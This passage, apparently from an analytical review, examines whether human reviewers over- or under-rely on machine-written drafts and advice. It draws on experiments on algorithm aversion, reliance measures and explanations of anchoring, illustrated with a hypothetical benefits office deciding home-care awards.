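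Two other syntheses suggest that general aversion to AI is modest and may be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations among consumers. It describes their resistance as highly dependent on context, quick to change and often produced by how researchers study it. Li's meta-analysis of AI acceptance, which covers 287 effect sizes and more than 119,000 people, also found a small and decreasing reluctance. Most reviewers are employees rather than consumers, and an employer may require them to use the system, so these averages are a poor guide to how much any given office will discount its drafts. The possible decline in aversion also makes it risky to predict today's behaviour from experiments of a decade ago.

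### Suggestions that fit what the reviewer already thinks

Reviewers may show selective adherence, which means following a machine's advice when it matches their prior view or a stereotype and ignoring it otherwise. This would be especially harmful in public decisions, because an official could reject a score that favoured a minority applicant and accept an equally doubtful score that did not.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested this view in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants considered teachers' performance. They saw a prediction that conflicted with other evidence in the file. Some were told that it came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Most participants overrode the prediction, and they did not follow the algorithm more than the expert.

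Alon-Barkat and Busuioc take this as a lack of evidence for automation bias. It does show that calling the source an algorithm didn't make participants more likely to follow the prediction. But comparing two sources of the same prediction can't show how much the prediction itself influenced people. A high rate of overrides also doesn't show that participants discounted good advice, since the rest of the file gave them a reason to reject the prediction.

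The second experiment had 904 participants and also varied the ethnic background of the teacher with the low score. When that teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, 12.3% of participants followed the score, compared with 8.6% otherwise. If the groups were of equal size, the difference is about 17 people. If ethnicity made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in twelve (two-sided p = 0.083).

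The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found the opposite gap. When the score counted against the minority teacher, 5.0% followed it, compared with 8.3% when it counted against the other teacher. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that civil servants had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results in decisions about childcare benefits. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and testing it would require a new experiment.

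Together, the second and third experiments provide very little evidence that people follow scores more readily when the scores fit an ethnic stereotype. If each experiment split its participants equally, the combined rates are about 7.9% for the minority teacher and 8.4% for the other. Combining the samples could hide opposite tendencies among citizens and civil servants, but civil servants are the ones who review such scores at work.

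The evidence is somewhat better for professional expectations. *Just Like I Thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports an experiment in which 124 Dutch police officers completed 294 scenarios between them. Each scenario described a burglary, a stabbing or a cash machine robbery, and asked the officer which of two places to go to to help close off the area. A mock AI system recommended one of the two.

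Interviews with police officers had shown which place they would find more natural. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expect the robbers to flee by fast car along a main road, so the place near the highway fitted their experience. Selten and colleagues randomly assigned whether the system recommended the expected or the unexpected place, and whether it added a short explanation, such as that robbery suspects often leave by the highway. About half of the cases included an explanation.

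Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. The average was 5.25 when it matched their professional judgment and 4.87 when it did not, a significant difference. Explanations had no significant effect on trust. Both averages are above the scale's midpoint, so officers trusted the recommendations that did not match their judgment slightly less but did not reject them as worthless.

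Selten and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias, a tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already believes. A supporter of the information view would disagree, because an officer who knows that robbers usually take the highway has some reason to think that a system that suggests somewhere else is wrong. Trusting the system less would be an error only if the officer gave that experience too much weight, and the experiment could not test this because it had no correct answers.

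The effect on behaviour also seems small. Selten and colleagues tested for it only through the link between trust and following the system. In their model, each additional point of trust raised the odds of following the recommendation by about 28%, so the 0.38-point gap in trust between expected and unexpected recommendations would raise the odds by about 10%. If 50% of officers would otherwise have followed the system, 52% would do so. Fit with experience might also affect the choice in ways that the trust ratings miss. A group that received no recommendation could have shown how often officers go to the expected place anyway, but Selten and colleagues left it out of the analysis because it did not bear on their hypotheses.

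### The anchoring view's reply

Supporters of the anchoring view can accept the judge-adviser results but interpret them differently. If the final answer gives the advice a weight of 0.3, it gives the judge's first estimate a weight of 0.7. In the standard experiment, that estimate is the first number the judge has considered, and the judge has just committed to it. The reported neglect of advice could therefore be another case of anchoring, with the judge's own estimate as the anchor.

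Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) give this reply some support. They argue that having a prior opinion biases how people weigh others' opinions. This bias reduces accuracy more when several other opinions are available, because people give them about the same total weight almost regardless of how many there are. An official who had already settled on 20 hours might thus give three independent proposals of 40 hours about as much weight as a single one.

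Commitment is only one possible explanation for why judges stay close to their first estimates, however. Those estimates also reflect what the judges know, and judges may remember their reasons or feel confident. The standard design can't separate these causes from the effect of order, because the judge's own estimate always comes first.

Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists were closer to the situation the reply describes, because few of them are likely to have remembered their unaided estimates after the two-week break. The AI estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the pathologist's earlier estimate did. That is less discounting than usual, as the anchoring view would predict. But the AI estimates may also have been good enough to deserve that weight. And a pathologist's judgment of the same image can change over two weeks even without advice, which would make the earlier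 estimate look less influential than the pathologist's current opinion really was.

The Dutch participants saw the recommendation along with the file and had not written down an answer first, yet most of those in the teacher experiments overrode it. A defender of the discounting view can cite this result, but the files in those experiments contained evidence that contradicted the score, and the police scenarios described situations the officers knew well. Both gave people an immediate reason to disagree. An official who opens an unfamiliar application with a plausible draft on top may have no such reason, and may never form the independent estimate that egocentric discounting requires.

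## The view that following a draft is usually good use of information

An official who has no reason to disagree with a draft may be right to sign it. The drafter has usually read the same file, and may know the rules better or have handled more applications like it. If the information view is right, an office that trained its reviewers to resist drafts would make worse decisions.

### Why two estimates can be better than one

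The usual argument for moving halfway towards an equally good draft is that independent errors partly cancel. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* makes a simpler argument that doesn't require independence. Suppose an official would award 20 hours of care and the draft proposes 40. If the applicant needs 32 hours, the two figures are off by 12 and 8, or 10 on average, but an award of 30 is off by only 2. If the applicant needs 45 hours, both figures are too low, and an award of 30 is off by 15, the average of 25 and 5. The error from averaging is therefore never larger than the average of the two errors, and it is smaller whenever the truth lies between the estimates, which the paper calls bracketing. Many participants in its experiments wrongly believed that an average would be no more accurate than the typical judge, which could explain some of the reluctance to take advice.

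The best weight on a more accurate draft also depends on whether the draft and the reviewer tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely if they rely on the same incomplete medical report. Let σr and σd be the typical errors of the reviewer and the draft, and ρ the correlation between their errors. If neither leans high or low, then

best weight on the draft = (σr² − ρσrσd) / (σr² + σd² − 2ρσrσd)

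If a draft's typical error is half the reviewer's, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors raises the best weight on the draft from 80% to 100%. The reviewer's estimate is then too noisy, and too similar to the draft, to improve on it. An official who adopts such a draft unchanged may look anchored even though they are making the best possible use of the information.

The argument requires the reviewer to have a fair idea of how good the draft is. It also works differently for decisions with no middle option, such as whether to grant or refuse an application. A reviewer who disagrees with the draft on such a decision should pick whichever answer is more likely to be right for that application.

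### One thousand files

Suppose an office decides 1,000 applications, each of which has one right answer, grant or refuse. Of the drafts, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Reviewers working without drafts decide 850 files correctly: 780 of those where the draft would have been right and 70 of those where it would have been wrong. With the drafts in front of them, they produce these results:

| | Reviewer keeps the draft | Reviewer changes the draft | Total |
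|---|---|---|---|
| Draft is right | 890 right decisions | 10 wrong decisions | 900 |
| Draft is wrong | 60 wrong decisions | 40 right decisions | 100 |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. Reviewers overrelied on the 60 wrong drafts they kept and underrelied on the 10 correct drafts they spoiled. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, call these errors undercorrection and overcorrection.

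The reviewers approve 950 drafts (95%) and decide 930 files (93%) correctly, compared with 85% for reviewers alone and 90% for the drafts alone. But in the 100 files with a wrong draft, seeing the draft lowers the number of correct decisions from 70 to 40.

The information view and the anchoring view can both be right about this office, because the first concerns the value of relying on drafts as a general policy and the second concerns a draft's effect on a particular decision. Relying on the drafts reduced errors overall, avoiding 110 in the files with correct drafts and adding 30 in the files with wrong ones. But in at least 30 files, a wrong draft led reviewers to a wrong decision when they would have reached the right one alone.

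Even those 30 losses don't prove that the reviewers reasoned badly. Their unaided answers differ from the drafts in 190 files, and the draft is right in 120 of them, or 63%. A reviewer who knew this, and had no other way to tell who was right, should follow the draft every time. Reviewers would then lose the 70 correct answers they could have reached alone when the draft was wrong, but their overall accuracy would still rise from 85% to 90%. Showing that a reviewer was wrong to follow a bad draft would require evidence that something in the file should have changed the reviewer's mind.

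An approval rate of 95% is compatible with very different levels of accuracy. Accuracy would have been 95% if all 50 changes had corrected wrong drafts, but only 85%, no better than working without drafts, if they had all made correct drafts wrong.

### Measures that use the reviewer's first answer

A reviewer who keeps a right draft may have learned from it or may have agreed with it all along. The table can't separate the two. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, as researchers do when they measure weight of advice. They set aside the cases where the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

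relative AI reliance = cases where the person was wrong, the advice was right and the person switched to it / all cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person was right, the advice was wrong and the person kept the first answer / all cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same ratios to study how bias in an AI system affects reliance on it.

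To apply these measures to the office, suppose that the reviewers recorded their own answers before seeing the drafts and changed a draft only when it contradicted their answer. In 120 files the reviewer was wrong and the draft was right. Reviewers accepted the draft in 110 of these, so relative AI reliance is 0.92. In another 70 files the reviewer was right and the draft was wrong. Reviewers kept their own answer in 40 of these, so relative self-reliance is 0.57.

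The same behaviour can look rare or common depending on the denominator. Rosbach and colleagues reported that wrong AI advice overturned correct assessments at a rate of about 7%, but they divided by all the assessments pathologists made with AI help, including those where the advice was right. Calculated that way, the office's rate is 3% (30 out of 1,000), but it is 43% (30 out of 70) among the files where such an error was possible.

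Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who saw only the system's verdict had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But a self-reliance of 72% means participants switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice (30%). They seem to have been generally reluctant to switch and almost unable to tell when they should.

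A second group also saw which words had influenced the system's verdict. These participants switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time. This suggests they were slightly better at telling the two apart, although the rise from 30% to 39% was only borderline significant. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Explanations improved reliance overall by 2 to 4 percentage points, but participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations as without them. Including reasons in a draft may therefore make reviewers more likely to agree where it is right, without making its errors easier to see.

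Schemmer and colleagues' participants can also hardly be faulted for ignoring so much correct advice. The researchers chose reviews on which the system, normally 86% accurate, was right only half the time, which is no better than a coin toss on a question with two possible answers. They did not tell participants how accurate the system was.

### Following too often, or following the wrong drafts

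Counting accepted errors can suggest the wrong remedy. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. They would have done better by always following the advice, which suggests that they relied on it too little. Yet most of their visible errors may be wrong suggestions that they accepted, which makes it look as if they relied on it too much. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that this contradiction arises because the usual definition of reliance covers both how often people follow advice and whether they follow it in the right cases.

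Guo and colleagues separate the problems by comparing real decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker, who must choose between the person's own answer and the advice. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the decision-maker follows the advice. At the office, reviewers accepted 110 right drafts and 30 wrong ones over their own first answers, so the reliance level is 140 of 190 disagreements, or 74%.

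The calculation requires four scores, which for the office are simply percentages of right decisions:

- The baseline is 90%, the better of always following the draft and always following the reviewer.
- The benchmark is 97%, which an ideal decision-maker would reach by choosing the right answer in all 190 disagreements. Reviewer and draft are both wrong in the other 30 files.
- The constrained benchmark is 95%, the best result possible for someone who must accept the draft in 140 disagreements. That person would accept all 120 right drafts and be forced to accept 20 wrong ones.
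- The actual score is 93%.

Guo and colleagues then divide the shortfall into two losses, each as a share of the 7 points between the baseline and the benchmark:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline) = (97 − 95) / 7 = 0.29

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline) = (95 − 93) / 7 = 0.29

Half of the office's shortfall thus comes from following drafts too often, and half from following them in the wrong files. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could remove at most the first half. To remove the second, reviewers need help recognising which drafts are wrong.

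The 97% benchmark assumes that every file contains enough evidence to settle the disagreement. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark calculated from known outcomes is an upper bound. If the files contained no useful clues, an ideal decision-maker would follow the draft in every disagreement and score 90%, and a reliance level of 74% would count as too low. The office's reviewers scored 93%, so they must have had some clues. But whether they relied too much on the drafts depends on how much useful evidence in the files they failed to use, which is usually the hardest quantity to measure.

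When Guo and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments, they often found that people lost more by misjudging which advice to follow than by following too much or too little of it. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The participants accepted its answers too often, and Bansal and colleagues had suggested that this overreliance might explain why the system's explanations did not help. Guo and colleagues found that accepting too many answers lowered performance very little, and that most of the loss came from misjudging which ones to accept. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions.

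### Whether people improve on the machine

The information view predicts that reviewers will do better with machine-written drafts than without them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, using 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but they underperformed whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

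The result depended strongly on who was better alone. When people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the system was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
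| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, and the figures fit that explanation. When a person makes the final decision, accuracy equals the machine's accuracy, plus the wrong answers the person corrects, minus the right answers the person spoils. In the bird task, participants must have corrected at least 17 of the machine's 27 wrong answers per 100. In the hotel task, the right answers they spoiled outnumbered the wrong ones they corrected by 4 per 100.

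In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's input, much as a reviewer does with a draft. The results therefore support the information view's claim that suggestions help, but they also show that people often don't get the full benefit of a good one. The shortfall when the machine is better fits the discounting view well, because a reviewer who approved everything would have matched the machine. The first comparison, between people with and without help, still matters more to an office that can't legally leave decisions to a machine.

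These experiments mostly predate the AI systems that now write drafts. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (0.45 to 0.61). In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The intervals overlap with those from 2024, so these results don't show that the benefit or the shortfall has changed.

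Working with an AI system improved people's performance over working alone by more when the system was better at the task than they were, as the information view would predict. People also did better when they divided the work with the system, for instance by handling different parts of a task. These patterns come from comparisons between studies and may have other causes.

AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, so the average gain may be too high. Removing outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20 but did not eliminate it, so its direction is more certain than its size.

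### Errors that every reviewer shares

The main objection to the information view is that an average gain can hide shared, systematic errors. Beck and colleagues study data labelling, in which people often correct labels that a machine has suggested. They cite evidence that errors in this kind of work tend to be more systematic than those of people working alone. They also warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when everyone has seen the same suggestion.

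In the example office, reviewers working alone make 150 errors. With drafts they make 70, but 60 of these come from the drafts. Suppose the 100 wrong drafts all concern applicants who need help at night, because the template leaves out night care. Those applicants' chance of a correct decision falls from 70% to 40%, while everyone else's rises from 87% to 99%.

A second reviewer would protect these applicants less than the office might expect. If each reviewer has the same chance of error in every such file and they work separately without drafts, both will be wrong in 9% of the files. If both see the draft, this rises to 36%.

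Supporters of the information view can reply that systematic errors are also the easiest to repair. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish them from random errors, which have no pattern for a reviewer to recognise. Once the office discovers the fault, it can correct the template or withhold drafts for applicants who need help at night. If reviewers decided those 100 files alone, they would get 70 right instead of 40, and the office's overall accuracy would rise from 93% to 96%. No single repair could raise accuracy as much if the errors were scattered. People working alone can also make the same errors as each other, especially if they had the same training.

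This reply is persuasive only if someone finds the fault. Even if nobody did, the office's approval rate and overall accuracy would look good, and its reviewers would often agree with one another. To find the fault, the office would need to have reviewers decide some files without a draft and compare the results for different kinds of applicant.

Until then, the case for the drafts depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The drafts prevent 110 errors among other applicants and add 30 among those who need help at night. If an error for someone who needs help at night does more than about 3.7 times as much harm as an error for another applicant, the office would do better without drafts, even though its accuracy would fall to 85%.

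## Whether the pull is an error or an inference: rival explanations of anchoring

An official who would have awarded 20 hours of home care without a draft might award 28 after reading one that proposes 40. The official may have started at 40 and adjusted down too little. Or the draft may have brought the applicant's falls to mind, so that the official forgot that the applicant's daughter helps. Or, as the information view suggests, the official may have inferred that the drafter had a good reason for choosing 40. More effort would change the award under the first explanation, another look at the file under the second, and a reason to doubt the drafter under the third.

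### Starting at the draft and stopping too soon

Tversky and Kahneman originally explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, describe this adjustment as a loop. A person decides whether the true value is above or below the anchor, moves to a first estimate in that direction and checks whether it seems reasonable. If it doesn't, the person moves further and checks again. Most people find a wide range of answers reasonable, so they tend to stop at the edge of the range nearest the anchor.

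Suppose an official could defend any award from 15 to 28 hours. Given a draft of 40 hours, the official lowers it to 28 and stops. Given a draft of 5, the same official raises it to 15 and stops. The awards differ by 13 hours and the drafts by 35, so the anchoring index is 0.37, about the same as for the wheel of fortune, even though the official never treated either draft as evidence.

If people stop adjusting when an answer seems good enough, those with more at stake should set a higher standard and move further from the anchor, but in most experiments they did not. Chapman and Johnson concluded in a 2002 review that incentives do little or nothing to reduce anchoring, and many psychologists decided that people don't adjust at all from a number that someone else gives them.

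Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich argued that people do adjust from anchors they think of themselves. Someone trying to remember when George Washington became president might think of 1776, know that the answer is later, and count forward. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), they reported that participants who described their thinking mentioned adjusting only from self-generated anchors. In *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005), they argued that numbers supplied by others affect judgment through a separate mechanism. If they are right, insufficient adjustment can't explain why a draft anchors its reviewer, because the reviewer didn't generate it.

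### Not knowing which way to move

Simmons and colleagues thought incentives had failed for a simpler reason: people did not know which way to adjust their guesses. Suppose someone who knows nothing about buffalo has to say whether one has more or fewer than 500,000 hairs, and guesses 520,000. Offering money for accuracy gives that person no reason to go higher. The first guess may have gone too far, or in the wrong direction, so moving back towards 500,000 is just as sensible.

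An initial study tested whether knowing the direction of the true answer affects how people judge their own adjustment from an anchor. In it, 179 students estimated the distance from Detroit to Phoenix, with 1,200 miles as the anchor. Some were told that the true distance was shorter, and the others had to guess whether it was shorter or longer. Afterwards, 51% of those who were told the direction thought they had not moved far enough from the anchor, compared with 27% of those who had guessed.

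In a second experiment, 249 students answered ten questions, each with a high or low anchor. For the length of the Mississippi, the anchor was either 1,200 or 3,500 miles. Some students could win $100 for the most accurate answers. The prize moved estimates further from the anchors only among students who knew whether the true answer was above or below the anchor, and in that group it lowered the anchoring index on all ten questions.

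Knowing the direction also reduced the average index, from 0.51 to 0.32. Simmons and colleagues suggest that some of the usual effect comes from people who adjust from the anchor in the wrong direction. The Mississippi is about 2,320 miles long, so a student who sees an anchor of 3,500 and guesses 4,000 widens the gap between the groups without staying especially close to the anchor. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also found weaker effects when the anchor came with information about direction.

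The same pattern appeared with self-generated anchors. Participants estimated either the highest body temperature ever recorded in a person or the average temperature of a bobcat, and most started from normal human temperature. They could then revise their answers for a chance to win a gift card. Those estimating the human record, which is obviously above normal, moved further from their starting point, while those estimating the bobcat's temperature moved back towards it. Whether people know which direction to adjust therefore seems to matter more than whether the anchor was self-generated or supplied.

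Several of these results barely reached statistical significance. The bobcat analysis also used only 225 of the 331 participants, partly because some did not know normal body temperature or had not used it. But the pattern appeared in several experiments that varied people's knowledge of the direction in different ways, so it is unlikely to depend on one procedure.

Like someone thinking about a bobcat, an official with a plausible draft of 40 hours doesn't know whether the right figure is higher or lower, so being asked to take more care doesn't help them decide which way to adjust. If they learned that drafts from that template usually run high, they would know to adjust downward. On this account, the official needs information about the draft's likely error as well as a reason to work harder.

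### Racing the clock

If people adjust in steps and stop too soon, cutting their time should leave them closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, wrote this idea as an equation. A person moves a fixed distance at each step, waits a fixed time between steps and makes a limited number of them:

adjustment after time t = step size × number of full pauses in t, up to the maximum number of steps

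Suppose an official starts from a draft award of 40 hours and lowers it by 3 hours every 10 seconds, stopping after four cuts. The award would be 34 hours after 25 seconds and would reach its final value of 28 after 40 seconds. Interrupting the official before then would leave the award closer to the draft.

Röseler and colleagues tested this prediction in four preregistered studies with 898 participants in total. The average correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.045 to 0.086. They concluded that researchers should discard the current version of the model.

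Some of the studies were weaker tests than that interval suggests. In the first, 180 people estimated river lengths after seeing hints of half or twice the true figure. The anchors had a very large effect, but it was not significantly larger among people with a two-minute limit. People without a limit took a median of 266 seconds for 30 rivers, or about 9 seconds each. Those with the limit took 124 seconds, but most completed only 12 to 17 rivers, or 7 to 10 seconds each. The limit may therefore have left them almost as much time for each answer.

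Two other studies found no ordinary anchoring effect, so they could not test whether time pressure strengthens it. In one, 290 people marked distances between cities on a line, and their answers moved away from the anchors. In the other, 60 people chose between two possible counts of the letter "b" in a grid, and the anchors had no significant effect on their choices.

The fourth study is more informative. Röseler and colleagues asked 368 people three of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, including the top speed of a house cat, and gave some of them 7 seconds for each. The limit cut the average response time from 9.9 seconds to 4.2. Anchoring was strong, but not significantly stronger under the limit. The researchers had excluded 52 people who missed the limit at least once, and who may have been the slowest to adjust. The study could also have missed a small effect. Still, the result counts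 against the idea that people move steadily away from an anchor for as long as they have time.

Röseler and colleagues suggest that people may adjust both away from the anchor and back towards it. That would explain why extra time doesn't reliably weaken the pull, and it agrees with Simmons and colleagues. However, a model that allows movement both ways can explain almost any result unless it also predicts which way people will go. Simmons and colleagues predict that people will move away from the anchor when they know which direction to adjust. Participants in the river study were told the direction, yet the time limit made no clear difference. This counts somewhat against their account, although the limit was weak and having more time is not the same as being more motivated.

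### How large a change feels acceptable

People may also stop adjusting because a larger change would feel extreme. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, tested this in seven studies with 5,279 participants. In six, people were less likely to adjust by more than a given amount when that amount was closer to the largest change allowed. For example, fewer officials might cut 8 hours from a draft if the form allowed changes of up to 10 hours than if it allowed up to 30.

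The limits in these experiments were obviously irrelevant to the answer, so letting them influence it was an error. A limit in an office, however, may indicate how large a correction a draft normally needs. An official who hesitates to exceed it may be drawing a reasonable conclusion about the drafts, or may not want to stand out.

In *Pushing away from representative advice* (2015), Rader, Soll and Larrick compared people who saw advice before forming an opinion with people who made their own estimate first and then revised it. Across five studies, those who saw the advice first adjusted away from it, and fewer of their estimates were close to it. This is a problem for the simple version of the anchoring view, which predicts that they would stay closer to the advice.

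Fewer estimates near the advice do not necessarily mean that the advice had less influence on average. Suppose ten officials open a draft of 40 hours and each cuts it to 34. Ten others each write down 20 before opening the draft, then three keep their answer and seven switch to 40. Both groups average 34 hours, but only the second includes officials who approved the draft unchanged. Officials who start from a draft may think they are supposed to change it.

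### Looking for evidence that fits

Mussweiler and Strack's theory of selective accessibility explains anchoring without adjustment. As Simmons and colleagues describe the 1997 version, a person who sees an anchor tests whether the true value might equal it, and testing a possibility tends to bring to mind facts that support it.

This explained why incentives had so little effect. A person who thinks harder with a biased set of facts will still reach a biased answer. Money or extra care would help only if it got the person to consider the neglected facts.

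The theory also predicts that someone who has just compared the average price of a car with a very high figure will find it easier to think of expensive cars. Researchers can test this without asking for an estimate. Štěpán Bahník reported in 2021 that anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value. In 2019, Harris and colleagues had reported failures to replicate a key result of the theory. Röseler and colleagues cite both works and consider the theory falsified.

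These results may not falsify every version of the idea, but they cast serious doubt on the claim that an anchor changes what people retrieve from memory. That claim matters less for a reviewer who has the file open and doesn't have to rely on memory. If a draft lists the applicant's falls but omits the daughter, the reviewer might look through the file for the facts the draft mentions and miss the rest. Experiments on general-knowledge questions don't test this, because the participants have no file to search.

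Simmons and colleagues also point out that evidence for one of these processes is not evidence against the other. An official could start from 40, recall mainly the facts that support a high award, and still adjust downwards.

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor changes how people use a numerical scale but not their impression of what they are judging. On this theory, an award of 28 hours sounds smaller after a draft of 40, but the official's view of the applicant's needs hasn't changed. If so, the draft should have no effect when officials express their view in another form, for instance by choosing the past applicant whose needs were most similar. Bahník also tested this theory and reported anchoring without scale distortion. Even if correct, the theory could not explain why reviewers keep a drafted paragraph, because paragraphs have no numerical scale.

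### What being given a number implies

People normally assume that others say things for a reason. The philosopher Paul Grice made this assumption central to his account of conversation, and the psychologist Norbert Schwarz applied it to research participants. If an experimenter asks whether a river is longer than 1,200 miles, a participant may suppose that 1,200 is a sensible figure to ask about and reasonably take it as a hint, even though the experimenter considers it arbitrary.

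This explanation suits drafts especially well, since a drafter who proposes 40 hours is expected to choose a relevant number. It predicts that the pull will depend on what the reviewer believes about the drafter, and that a randomly chosen number will have no pull.

To guard against such hints, Simmons and colleagues told participants in most of their experiments that the anchors were uninformative. The students in the Mississippi experiment received a similar instruction, yet the average anchoring index among those who didn't know the direction was 0.51, slightly above Jacowitz and Kahneman's 0.49. Hints therefore seem unlikely to account for the whole effect. But the students may not have fully believed the instruction, and the two anchors for every question lay on either side of the truth.

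Visibly random anchors are a better test than numbers that come from a person, because some movement towards a person's number is reasonable and nobody can say exactly how much. If people can see that a number was drawn at random, any systematic movement towards it is an error, even if listening to others is generally a good policy.

Many anchoring experiments don't meet this standard. Röseler and colleagues note that Jacowitz and Kahneman's paper doesn't report whether participants were led to see the anchors as random. Many later studies presented the anchors as other participants' answers or didn't explain them. These studies show that the anchors influenced people, but they can't show that this influence was an error.

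#### Advice that people know is useless

Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, ran a test that was closer to reviewing. Their four experiments used the judge-adviser design, in which people first give their own estimate, but described some of the advice as useless. Participants still moved systematically towards the useless advice, although its average weight should be zero on the information view and it should be especially easy to ignore on the discounting view.

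Schultze (2010) had found the same inability in an earlier dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* ("The overuse of invalid advice"). Participants gave a lot of weight to advice from supposedly competent advisers but did not completely disregard useless advice.

Some participants may have used the advice on purpose, perhaps because they doubted that a researcher would show them something useless. Schultze and colleagues found that the movement remained after they controlled for intentional use. This makes deliberate inference a less likely explanation, but the control is only as good as the measure of people's intentions. The estate agents who denied using the listing price show how hard intentions are to establish.

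Schultze and colleagues also found that this part of the movement did not depend on the quality of the advice. If so, the weight people give to any suggestion has two parts:

weight of advice = fixed pull of the number + weight given to its apparent quality

Suppose that officials who start at 20 hours move to 22 after seeing a random 40 and to 28 after seeing a colleague's 40. They give the 40 a weight of 0.1 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. The fixed pull would account for 2 of the 8 hours that the colleague's draft added, and the officials' opinion of the colleague could account for the other 6. An office could make the same comparison to find out how much of the movement could be an inference.

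Even with the fixed part, the final weight on the draft can still be too low. If the colleague who wrote the draft is as accurate as the official, the best weight is 0.5, so an official who gives it 0.4 is underweighting it. The anchoring error would then partly offset the official's tendency to favour their own answer. If the draft is useless, it should get no weight, and the error makes the award worse on average.

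#### When the adviser is a machine

The same dispute arises over recommendations from AI systems. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (2025), Jason Collins criticises two experiments in which Rastogi and colleagues asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. The workers were told that an AI system was 85% accurate, as it was in the training examples. In the first experiment's main task, the researchers reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions, reducing its accuracy to 58%. They treated agreement with wrong predictions as a sign of anchoring bias.

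Collins objects that the workers were relying on what the experimenters had told them. He also notes that a pass-or-fail prediction can't show whether a worker adjusted from the machine's answer or accepted it unless something looked wrong. In the second experiment, the arrangements that made workers less likely to follow wrong recommendations also made them less likely to follow right ones, so overall accuracy stayed about the same.

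He is right that these results don't prove bad reasoning. A worker who believes the 85% figure should follow the system unless the student's record gives a strong reason not to. But the workers could also have been pulled automatically toward the recommendations, beyond what was reasonable, as Schultze and colleagues' participants were. Testing this would require a group that knew the recommendations were random.

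### Stopping early on purpose

Falk Lieder and colleagues argued in 2018 that insufficient adjustment can be a sensible use of limited time and effort. Each further adjustment takes more effort and improves the answer less than the one before, so a person should stop when the next improvement isn't worth the effort. Their final answer will be closer to the starting point than it would be after unlimited thought.

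As a simplified example, suppose an official has a draft award of 40 hours, and a complete review would lead to 24. Each five-minute check closes half of the remaining gap, so the first removes 8 hours of error, the second 4, and the third 2. If the official is willing to work two minutes to remove each hour of error, the first check justifies 16 minutes and the second 8, but the third justifies only 4, less than the five it takes. The official therefore stops after two checks and awards 28 hours.

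If errors mattered twice as much, a third check would be worthwhile and the award would fall to 26. If each check took ten minutes instead of five, the official would stop after the first and award 32. A real official can't know what a complete review would find, but may know from experience how much each check usually changes an award.

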